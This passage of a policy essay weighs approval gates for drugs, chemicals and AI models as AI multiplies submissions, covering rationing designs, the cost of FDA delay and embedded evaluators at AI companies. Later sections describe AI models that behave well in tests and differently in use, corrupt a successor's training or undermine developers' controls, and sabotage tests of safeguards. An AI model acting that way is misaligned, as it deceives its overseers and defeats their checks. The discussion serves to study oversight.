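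This protects the quality of review but not its speed. If demand keeps growing at a compound rate, the institution must either admit a shrinking share of submissions or let the queue grow without limit. Naito would rather the institution decide openly who waits than let the quality of review decline unnoticed.

The institution would also score each submission by counting features such as pages and claims, or clinical trials for a drug. It would divide each count by the median for past submissions, raise any ratio below 1 to 1, and multiply the ratios. If each feature had equal weight, a patent application with twice the median number of pages, claims and references would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Multiplying the ratios would penalize submissions that inflate several features at once.

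Applicants adapt to such rules. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants wrote fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Language models make that kind of rewriting easy, and Naito expects the score to lose its effect eventually.

Submitters who exceed a threshold score or their allowance of submissions would have to give up some of their own time. In Naito's example, they would wait under supervision for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission at eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. Fees would be simpler, but a fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many other applicants.

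Naito describes waiting only to prove that such a rule is possible, and does not recommend it as it stands. A wait would hardly deter anyone with a lot to gain. If a submission is worth 333 hours of wages and scores twice the threshold, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the submitter. A promising drug is worth far more to its maker than 333 hours of wages.

Naito compared the full design with better staffing alone in a simulation with 100,000 random sets of assumptions. Submission volume grew by 10 to 27 percent a year and the time per submission by 10 to 40 percent. Load first exceeded capacity after a median of five years with better staffing alone and eight years with the full design, and the full design lasted longer in 91 percent of runs. In runs where applicants learned to defeat the score within about six years, however, it lasted longer in fewer than half. These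 percentages depend on the ranges Naito assumed, and no institution has tried the full design.

A limit on the number of submissions is a more reliable part of the design than better staffing. When the time per submission did not grow, the limit alone kept load within capacity for all 30 simulated years, while better staffing alone failed in 94.5 percent of runs. When volume grew by 50 to 100 percent a year, better staffing typically failed within two years and the full design lasted eight. Even with the full design, half of demand went unmet by year 10 and more than 90 percent by year 20 in the median run under the main assumptions.

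This rationing burdens some applicants more than others. Waiting in person is hardest for people with disabilities, people far from an office and people in poor countries, while rich applicants can hire others to wait for them. Identity checks create personal records, and long delays may breach legal rights to a timely decision. Naito suggests hardship waivers, a maximum wait, limits on the data institutions keep, and exemptions or priority for time-critical approvals.

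In Naito's view, overloaded institutions ration their attention anyway, by skimming files or trusting well-known applicants, and the resulting errors harm people who never appear before the reviewer. An institution should adopt the design only if it would prevent more harm than it causes, but nobody has estimated either amount. Legal opposition is also likely. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule allowing applicants 25 claims as of right, but rescinded it in 2009 after a court challenge.

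### Where the model fits product regulators

Because the model is uncalibrated, it cannot predict when a particular agency will be overwhelmed. Naito proposes that institutions compare reviewers' workloads with the errors found later, and insert known errors into files to see how many of them reviewers catch. The FDA or EPA could measure its own limits this way. Until an agency does so, it can tell from a longer queue that it is short of time, but not whether its reviewers are missing more errors.

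The prediction that hiring must eventually fail also depends on submissions continuing to grow. If AI raises each author's output by 89 percent and growth then stops, an office at full capacity can catch up by hiring 89 percent more staff. Submissions to arXiv have not levelled off yet, but Japan's surge consists of a single month.

Review capacity need not grow linearly either. If every applicant pays a fee that covers the cost of review, an agency's income grows as fast as its load. Naito treats fees mainly as a tax on volume and doesn't model this use of them. The agency would still have to find and train enough specialists, which it can't always do quickly even with the money, so fees weaken the argument but don't refute it.

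The assumption that anyone may submit is the hardest to apply to drugs, since no AI system can supply the patients for a trial. Naito accepts that submissions change more slowly when much of the preparation is physical work. The number of AI-designed drugs that reach FDA is therefore a better test of the model than the number of preprints. New-chemical notices are more vulnerable to a surge in submissions because they require little new evidence, and EPA already has a backlog of them.

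Expensive trials do not limit L, however. A company that files only one application can use AI to add hundreds of pages of analysis to it. Reviewers might then fall further behind even though the number of applications hardly changed, and a limit on submissions would not help.

People also disagree about what review is for. Naito judges an institution by the absolute number of serious failures. If AI triples the number of applications and halves their error rate, and reviewers catch the same share of errors as before, harmful approvals rise by half. But useful approvals could triple. For patients with no good treatment, a cap that keeps review thorough by postponing most applications might do more harm than the errors it prevents.

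## The view that approval gates already cost too much

A regulator can cause deaths by delaying a good drug as well as by approving a dangerous one. Critics of the approval gates argue that agencies try so hard to avoid bad approvals that their delays do more harm than their caution prevents. AI could make this worse, because if it finds more drugs that work, more patients will be waiting for them.

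### Two errors, one of them hard to see

A regulator makes a Type I error when it approves a useless or harmful product, and a Type II error when it rejects a good one. Delay is a milder form of the Type II error, since patients eventually get the drug but some die or get worse first. For a trial of a given size, a regulator can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial and a working drug often has an 80 percent chance. With those chances, a working drug is eight times as likely to fail as a useless one is to pass.

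FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from a free-market foundation, explains why the public notices deaths caused by bad drugs more than deaths caused by delays in approving good ones. Newspapers can name at least some of the people a bad drug killed. Those who died waiting for a good one are in an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can say which heart patient would have lived. The same imbalance explains the caution that Henry Miller complained of in FDA officials.

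Critics point to these deaths by comparing countries. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years more to approve it for high blood pressure. It cites expert estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. But it is easy to bias such comparisons by picking drugs that turned out well and leaving out ones like thalidomide, which also reached Europe first and caused severe birth defects.

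### How AI could raise the price of waiting

The COVID-19 vaccines showed that design can finish long before approval. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), Moderna settled the genetic sequence of its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and made the first batch for trials by 7 February. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design and the first batch took less than four weeks, while testing, scaling up and review took ten months, even though the government did all it could to speed them up. If AI makes quick design routine, patients with many other diseases could face the same wait.

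Suppose N candidate drugs are awaiting approval, a share π of them work, and each working drug would bring patients benefits worth b per month. A delay of T months deprives patients of benefits worth NπbT. If AI doubles N and nothing else changes, the loss doubles. But π and b may change too. If the queue grows tenfold but the share of working drugs falls from a half to a tenth, the loss only doubles. It rises even less if the new drugs do much the same as existing ones, because b is then smaller.

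AI may also produce treatments that fit the existing rules badly. Singer (2026) argues in *Cancer vaccines are advancing. Can regulators keep up?* that personalised cancer treatments strain a system designed for mass-produced drugs. A company can't run a trial with hundreds of patients on a vaccine made for one patient. Rare diseases pose a similar difficulty. Rangan (2026) reports in *Changing What We Ask Of The FDA* that only about 5 percent of the roughly 10,000 known rare diseases have an FDA-approved treatment.

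Faster FDA review would not shorten the wait by much. FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug when Congress introduced industry fees in 1992, but the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Trials take up most of the decade before approval. Critics therefore object mainly to the evidence FDA requires. The economist Tomas Philipson (2025), a former member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, urged Congress to relax or repeal the 1962 requirement that drugs be proven effective.

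### What the 1962 amendments cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the first well-known estimate of that requirement's cost in 1973. By Mulligan's account, Peltzman used earlier market trends to estimate that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year without the law, compared with the 16 they did introduce. The number of new American drugs also fell by 54 percent relative to Britain, which suggests that the slowdown was not simply worldwide.

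A drop in new drugs would benefit consumers if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman checked whether quality had improved. If patients and doctors give up on drugs that disappoint them, new drugs should have held their sales better once FDA was certifying that they worked, but sales held up no better. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a somewhat larger share of sales after the law than before. Peltzman concluded that the amendments hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

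This depends on whether sales show which drugs work. A patient who takes a useless pill for a cold recovers anyway and may buy it again. The libertarian magazine Reason (1973) admired the study and predicted that FDA would attack its premise that consumers can judge a drug's effectiveness. FDA has a good argument, because its review of older drugs found so many ineffective after years on sale. Peltzman's count of missing drugs is therefore more convincing than the conclusion that patients were worse off without them.

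The political scientist David Seidman said that early estimates of this kind met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers. He pointed out that the balance of risks and benefits depends partly on values that are hard to state or measure.

### From vaccines to ten trillion dollars

Mulligan avoids the problem of unknown drugs by estimating what a six-month delay to COVID-19 vaccines would cost. The simplest estimate multiplies half a year by 500,000 American deaths a year, a vaccine effectiveness of 90 percent and $2.1 million per life, a value adjusted for the age and health of those who died. The result is about $470 billion. A broader estimate, which counts the ordinary activities that people gave up to avoid infection, is about $1 trillion, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

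Mulligan also argues that delay drives people to untested substitutes that FDA doesn't regulate, including school closures. Most states closed their schools on the day Moderna first gave its vaccine to a volunteer, so no approval rule could have prevented the closures, though an earlier vaccine might have shortened them. The larger problem is that Mulligan argues from hindsight. Mulligan can use the 90 percent figure because trials measured it, and those trials took up much of the delay.

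The biggest recent estimate appeared in June 2026. *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, a report led by Philipson, values a one-year speed-up at more than $10 trillion, according to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*. Philipson (2026) explains the basic method in a newspaper article about the report, *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*. Americans bought about $676 billion worth of medical products in 2024, and Philipson assumes the benefit to consumers is around 15 times the price. Multiplying the two gives $10.1 trillion, almost exactly the report's figure.

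That is the value of one year's use of every medical product on the American market, which would be a fair measure of the gain if every product had arrived a year earlier. Drugs already on sale can't arrive earlier, so patients would receive the gain gradually, as new products replaced old ones, and only once, not every year. The multiple matters just as much, since a multiple of 5 would cut the total to $3.4 trillion. For a speed-up of one to six years, Philipson gives a range of $10 trillion to $49 trillion. *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention* (Hogberg, 2026) reports $4 trillion to $61 trillion from the same group's work.

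Unleash Prosperity Now, the advocacy affiliate of a free-market group, published the report. The group's announcement, Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026), doesn't name the report's funders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, commissioned a separate study from Philipson that valued medical innovation against four diseases at $167.5 trillion over 30 years. The report's estimate comes from campaigners, though none of this makes the arithmetic wrong. Unleash Prosperity (2026) has since credited the research with helping to launch a new FDA policy.

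### A standard of proof that depends on the disease

A more careful criticism is that the gate should stay but should not use the same threshold for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the trial size and threshold that would do the least expected harm to patients. They scored each disease's severity from 0 to 1, using deaths and disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment. They also counted the harm to trial participants who receive a bad drug and the delay caused by recruiting more people.

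For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold gave a useless drug a 27.9 percent chance of passing, compared with the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, the best threshold was 1.2 percent, which is stricter than the FDA's practice. In the published version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the best values were 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The 2015 paper covered 25 deadly diseases. The best threshold was looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of them and stricter for five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

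These results probably overstate how much approval standards should be loosened for the worst diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo treat the harm of rejecting a working drug as equal to the severity of the whole disease, so a drug that adds a few weeks of life counts as much as a cure. They also assume that half of all candidate drugs work.

A simplified version with a fixed trial size shows how much that last assumption matters. Let H be the harm per patient from approving a useless drug and B the loss per patient from rejecting a working one. The trial produces a score that averages 0 for useless drugs and m for working drugs, with normally distributed random variation and a standard deviation of 1. The regulator approves any drug that scores above z. The expected harm per candidate is

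(1 − π)H × P(useless drug passes) + πB × P(working drug fails).

Raising z shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Total harm is lowest where the two changes cancel out, at

z = m/2 + (1/m) ln[(1 − π)H / (πB)].

With m = 3.24, the usual threshold lets through 2.5 percent of useless drugs and 90 percent of working ones. The table shows the share of useless drugs the regulator should let through to minimise total harm.

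| Disease | 10% of candidates work | 50% work | 80% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: rejecting a working drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one (B = 10H) | 5.6% | 18% | 31% |
| Mild: rejecting a working drug is half as bad (B = H/2) | 0.6% | 3.3% | 8.0% |

If AI mainly adds weak candidates to trials, regulators should become stricter, even for deadly diseases. AI justifies looser standards only if it raises the share of candidates that work, not just the number of candidates.

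### Drugs that would have failed

Estimates of the benefit lost to delay often assume that every waiting drug works. Suppose a regulator approved every candidate drug for a severe disease without testing whether it works. The average gain per patient would be πB − (1 − π)H. With B = 10H and π = 10 percent, this equals H − 0.9H, or 0.1H. An estimate that counted every candidate as a success would credit each one with 10H, which is 100 times the true average. For the mild disease in the table, skipping the test would do more harm than good unless more than two thirds of candidates worked.

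A version of this objection applies to Philipson's $10 trillion. The sales figure comes largely from products that had to pass the existing gate, so it supports a reform that runs the same tests faster, but not one that drops them. Philipson replies that doctors already judge effectiveness for themselves when they prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA never reviewed. The present system is inconsistent here, although those doctors at least know that the drug passed a trial for another use.

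Patients also have to trust a medicine to benefit from it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants faster drug development, but its health policy director, Delaney (2026), argues for "never trading away the evidence standards that protect patients" in *How FDA Can Speed Drug Innovation Without Cutting Corners*. Companies with good drugs have a commercial reason to agree, because FDA approval distinguishes their products from worthless ones. In written testimony to the Senate, Ramachandran (2025) warned that patients and doctors may no longer be able to trust the agency blindly, and blamed policies that put industry interests and politics ahead of science. If approval were no longer reliable evidence about a drug, some patients would refuse drugs that work. Estimates of the harm from delay leave out that loss.

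### Who can afford to wait

Critics also argue that approval protects large companies from competition. A late-stage trial costs $282 million on average, according to Hogberg, and a large company can spread that cost over many products, while a small one may have only one. Unpredictable reviewers add to the risk. Companies told the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health policy, that they face a "reviewer lottery" in which crucial questions depend on a few individuals at FDA.

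Hogberg reports that small companies still account for over 65 percent of drugs in development, and that in the previous decade they originated 46 percent of the first-in-class cancer drugs that the FDA approved, while larger companies originated 14 percent. If the approval gate favours incumbents, it probably does so in the expensive final stages, where a small company may have to sell its drug or find a rich partner.

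The evidence is clearer for generic drugs, because patients have already used the original for years and a new manufacturer doesn't have to prove again that the drug works. Mulligan reports that in 2015 the median generic approval took 42 months, and that about a quarter of markets had only one approved generic manufacturer. A single generic sold for 6 percent less than the brand-name drug, but with two approved the discount was 48 percent. Delay therefore protects existing sellers and gives patients little in return. Offering faster review to some companies doesn't necessarily help newcomers either. The Cato Institute warns that when officials have wide discretion over who gets it, companies have a strong incentive to lobby for it.

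*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* extends the argument to AI models. It responds to a remark by Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. The White House chief of staff soon played the remark down. The essay argues that large AI companies could afford lawyers and a delayed launch, but start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers could not. It also points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

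That argument compares a drug's whole development with a model's time on the market. It would be fairer to use the time the FDA takes to review an application, but even 8 to 12 months would take up most of a model's useful life. A gate for AI would have to be much faster than the one for drugs, or cover only the few models that could do grave harm. A narrow gate would also exempt most small developers, which considerably weakens the argument that gates favor incumbents.

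### Monitoring instead of permission

Most of these critics still want some oversight. Rangan would have the FDA set a minimum safety standard for drugs that people buy privately, and keep full review of effectiveness and cost for drugs that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for. According to The Scientist, Philipson and the former FDA commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach proposed allowing drugs to be sold after promising early trials. Philipson's 2026 proposals include stronger incentives for companies to report evidence after launch, and more use of AI in approvals and later assessments.

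Under such a system, people would oversee AI-driven research mostly by watching its products in use. This can work for harms that appear quickly, are easy to recognise and stop when the product is withdrawn, but it works badly for a cancer that takes twenty years to develop or a chemical that stays in rivers. It is also a poor way to find out that a drug does nothing, because without a comparison group nobody knows how the patients would have fared without it. Once a drug is on sale, few patients have a reason to join a trial in which half of them get a placebo, and the regulator would have given up its best means of making the company fund such a trial.

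More products would make monitoring harder too. If AI brings ten new drugs to patients where there used to be one, doctors would have to work out which of several unfamiliar medicines caused a side effect. An agency with too few reviewers to assess drugs before approval could also lack the investigators to monitor them afterwards.

Setting the threshold by disease would preserve more human control, because officials would have to state openly how much harm they will accept in exchange for earlier access. But they would also need a figure for π, the chance that a candidate works. Companies would want to take that figure from the AI systems that designed the drug, and in the severe case above, raising π from 10 to 80 percent lets through more than five times as many useless drugs. If officials accepted the company's figure, they would still decide how much harm to accept, but the threshold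 would depend in large part on the company's model.

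## The view that approval gates check products, not research

Some people think that the point when a company asks to sell something or test it on people is the wrong place for human control. Other people, both supporters and critics of strict approval, tend to assume that the important decision comes then. AI systems can do a great deal of research before anyone has to ask permission, and some of it never leads to a product. If the danger lies in that research, even a flawless regulator would act too late.

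### Research that needs no approval

Nobody has to approve a mathematical proof before its author publishes it. Most software needs no approval either, though programs that work as medical devices or help fly aircraft do. Yet both proofs and software can do harm without becoming products. A fast method for factoring large numbers, for example, would endanger some widely used encryption as soon as someone published it.

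The US government tried to control such work in the 1990s, when its export rules required a licence for encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption algorithm as an academic project, sued because the rules restricted publishing and teaching it. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a federal district court sided with him and treated software as a topic of speech, but the case left no binding precedent.

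AI research on AI itself causes the most concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company reports that AI writes at least three quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A company can build a new model this way and use it internally before release without needing federal approval.

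Physical research does face approval gates, but only at a late stage. Drug developers reach their first one at human trials. A device maker can run bench tests without permission, and an aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate to fly a prototype but not to design or simulate one. The chemical exemption is broader than "small quantities" suggests, because EPA's rules set no fixed tonnage and allow whatever amount the research reasonably needs. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn its staff of health risks. A company could therefore use a robotic laboratory to make thousands of new substances a year without filing a premanufacture notice, as long as it made them only for research.

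Laboratories must still follow other laws, including workplace safety rules and registration requirements for the most dangerous pathogens. But these laws mostly govern how people handle hazardous materials, not whether anyone understands what an AI system is trying to discover.

### A separate gate for AI models

One remedy would be to require approval for the AI models themselves. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether this could work for "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. The paper defines approval regulation as a regime in which a company must run tests before a later step, such as release, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. This definition excludes mandatory testing without a veto and barriers to entry without testing.

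They find that frontier AI lacks much of what makes approval work for drugs. A drug is a fixed molecule, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Developers and users, however, can retrain an AI model or connect it to software that gives it new abilities. A regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product, and tests of one version might reveal little about the next.

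The risks of AI are also harder to estimate than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have established ways to measure how often it occurs. With AI, nobody may have thought of the most serious harm yet, much less estimated its probability. Testers look for harms they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during tests and differently in use.

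Unlike a failed drug, which threatens hardly anyone while it sits on a shelf, an AI model can be dangerous before release. Someone could steal its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and run it elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or even for operating the data centres where they train and store models.

They accept that approval may be possible. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could detect unreported projects, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. But they acknowledge that better algorithms could let smaller groups build such models. They also note that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and that Europe eventually moved towards the stricter American rules instead of weakening them. However,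 they admit that learning gradually is risky with AI because the first serious failure may be impossible to undo.

### Why American law makes this slow

American law makes it easier to control AI models than the ideas behind them. Congress would have to create a licensing regime explicitly, because the Supreme Court has since 2022 required clear authorisation from Congress for rules of major economic or political significance, and in 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher, who support licensing, believe a licence for training or releasing models would probably survive a free-speech challenge. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

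An agency with the authority to license models would still struggle to keep its rules up to date. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. A complex rule may need a 180-day comment period, which raises the total to 360 days.

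To ask ten or more companies identical questions, the agency also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The steps Mark and Scher list for this add up to 268 days, though they give a total of 208, which omits a final 60-day review. Some of this work could overlap with the rulemaking, but an update could still take about as long as companies often take to replace a model, which is 10 to 15 months.

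Congress could exempt the agency from these procedures. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", and a 2012 government survey found that they issued about a third of their rules without inviting comments. But a court blocked the federal mask mandate for travellers during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because it found that the health agency had misused this exception. Skipping public comment also gives outsiders one less chance to catch mistakes.

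The delay would matter less if the law set a general standard and let reviewers decide which tests meet it. Drug law, for example, requires "substantial evidence" without listing every acceptable trial. An AI agency would find such a standard harder to apply, because experts agree much less about what counts as good evidence that a model is safe.

### Risks inside AI companies

Since 2024 the argument has increasingly concerned what happens before a model's release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, objects that outsiders often used to examine only the finished model, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that a model with aims its developers never intended could do harm while only the company was using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on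 how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone can't show. Apollo has an interest in arguing for deeper access because it provides such assessments, but that doesn't invalidate its point about timing.

Whether people are losing control of this work is an empirical question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why the gap between needed and actual oversight could narrow or widen. It could narrow if automation frees researchers to check more. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously in a way employees would not accept. But the gap could widen if companies employ fewer researchers, if those who remain lose their hands-on knowledge, or if AI systems produce more experiments than people can follow. Faster progress would also make each decision more consequential, so the same amount of checking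 might no longer be enough.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures but do not estimate the gap. One measure would compare the share of defects in AI-written work that people reviewed closely with the share in work they barely reviewed. For another, a company would tell an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled test and count how often its safeguards detected it. Companies could also list which actions their AI systems may take without human approval. The list would show where a company has internal gates, and repeated versions would show whether it was removing them.

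### Fewer comments on more code

Some of the first data on this come from open-source software, where anyone can see who reviewed a change. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024.

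Among changes with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed near 80 percent. But in June 2026 reviewers wrote only 46 percent as many comments per thousand lines on these changes as in early 2024. On changes with detected AI use, the rate was 36 percent of the early-2024 figure.

Much of this fall reflects longer changes. In the monthly figures, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew by about two thirds between early 2024 and June 2026, from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.4 to 1.1. This still suggests thinner review, but less strongly than the fall in comments per line does. The line counts include automatically generated files, which people may never have examined closely. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer faults.

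The comparison between AI and human code is weaker still. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI from traces such as automatic signatures, which many tools don't leave, so some of the "non-AI" code surely came from AI. The share of changes that people reviewed fell most sharply among 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, from about half in early 2024 to a fifth in June 2026. But Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume, not by AI use, and the decline was smaller among projects that were active throughout. Frontier companies may also review their private code quite differently.

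### Examining the researchers

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible at short notice. The meeting would resemble the oral defence of a thesis. Researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer for them, and at least one person would have to explain each important aspect adequately. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody fully can.

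If the team failed the audit, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work, even for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. The audit would thus act as an approval gate inside the research process, based on evidence that humans understand the research.

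Auditors could cover a large organisation by sampling. If a fraction f of the work would fail, and they choose n pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 25 percent, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one badly understood experiment, but with f at 5 percent, the same chance requires 90 audits. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but it could easily miss the one badly understood experiment that causes a disaster.

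Nobody has tried these audits in practice. They also test whether researchers understand their work, not whether the work is sound. In an invented example, an engineer cannot justify leaving out an anomalous test result but still passes, because the engineer understands the problem once questioned. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as poor scientific judgment, for which the auditors would make recommendations rather than give a failing grade.

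### Outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to let outside assessors work inside them, but these assessors cannot stop a project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had previously reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An assessor in that position depends heavily on knowing what to ask for.

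In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. It can, however, require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

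That condition may be hard to meet as the work grows. Anthropic has also recruited the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

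OpenAI made narrower arrangements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes these pilot arrangements as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

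The publication terms Mowshowitz quotes show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers will at least learn that something is missing, even if they can't learn what it is.

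These programmes are voluntary, so a company could end them when they become inconvenient. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can't cancel these audits, but it may replace its main model between them. Embedded assessors can watch a model during training, when the company can still change it easily.

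### How far control over the exit reaches

Defenders of product approval can reply that a regulator who decides which products can be sold also influences the research behind them. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies run more tests, and follow the regulator's methods more closely, because they need results that it will accept. For example, toxicologists follow the FDA's rules on laboratory practice in animal studies if they want to use the results in an application. A company that expects to submit many more drugs also wants to keep the regulator's trust.

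A simple condition shows when this works. Let R be the value of approval to a company, c the cost of doing the earlier research responsibly, including lost time, and q the chance that the regulator discovers careless research and refuses approval because of it. The company has a financial reason to be careful if

qR > c.

If approval is worth $1 billion and careful research costs $50 million, q must exceed 5 percent. For drugs, R is large and the regulator can inspect the records behind an application, so the condition often holds. It is less likely to hold for new chemicals, because companies that don't have to produce new evidence may avoid tests that could reveal a problem.

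For AI models, a regulator would have little chance of discovering careless internal research without people inside the company. Embedded assessors could raise that chance, and the regulator could act on their findings by refusing a licence to release models. This control works best while a company has the most to gain from release. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on 85 studies that companies had promised to carry out after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of them. Similarly, a company that already uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research has gained part of the benefit before it applies for a licence.

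The threat of refusal has no effect on people who never intend to apply, such as a government that keeps its models secret or someone who uses AI to design a weapon. Refusal also comes too late if the research itself does irreversible harm. A regulator can refuse to approve a drug after a careless animal study before any patient has taken it, but refusing to license a model would not recover weights that had already been stolen.

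## Drugs: how much AI-generated work reaches the regulator

AI can multiply drug designs without giving FDA more to review, because the agency reviews nothing until a company wants to test a drug in people. FDA publishes how many filings it receives, how quickly it decides and, for marketing applications, how many hours its staff spend. Readers can therefore check whether AI designs are already leading to a large increase in applications.

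### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before the first trial, a company tests a molecule in cells and animals to learn how it behaves in the body and what starting dose should be safe. It then files an investigational new drug application (IND), and FDA has 30 days to stop the trial by imposing a clinical hold. Holds are a real obstacle. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, companies sent the agency 288 responses in fiscal year 2024 asking it to lift a hold, and it answered 91 percent within its 30-day target.

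Companies also submit longer files because they fear a hold. Mikhail, who is acting director of FDA's biologics centre and wants to simplify the process, says in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that companies "routinely over-submit data" because they are unsure what FDA needs for a first trial. AI could make this worse by making the extra pages easier to write.

Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Mikhail writes that phase 1 may take up to two years in the United States but takes nine months in China, which seems to compare an American worst case with an ordinary Chinese one. Many drugs do not get past phase 1, and Chancellor (2024), in *AI's Potential Must Reconcile With R&D And Regulatory Bottlenecks*,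 reports that its success rate has at times dropped below 40 percent.

A company whose drug passes all three phases can apply to sell it. FDA aims to decide 90 percent of priority applications within six months and 90 percent of standard ones within ten. Priority review is for drugs that could significantly improve treatment of a serious disease. For biologics and drugs with a new active ingredient, FDA counts this time from the end of its 60-day check that the application is complete, so the targets are eight and twelve months from submission. If a company submits major new data during the review, FDA gets three more months.

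Current median approval times of 8 and 12 months match these targets exactly. Reviewers evidently use all the time the targets allow, so the median would hardly change if they had to rush. The median for standard applications did reach 15 months in fiscal 2023, but FDA attributes this partly to an unusual number of novel drugs and three-month extensions.

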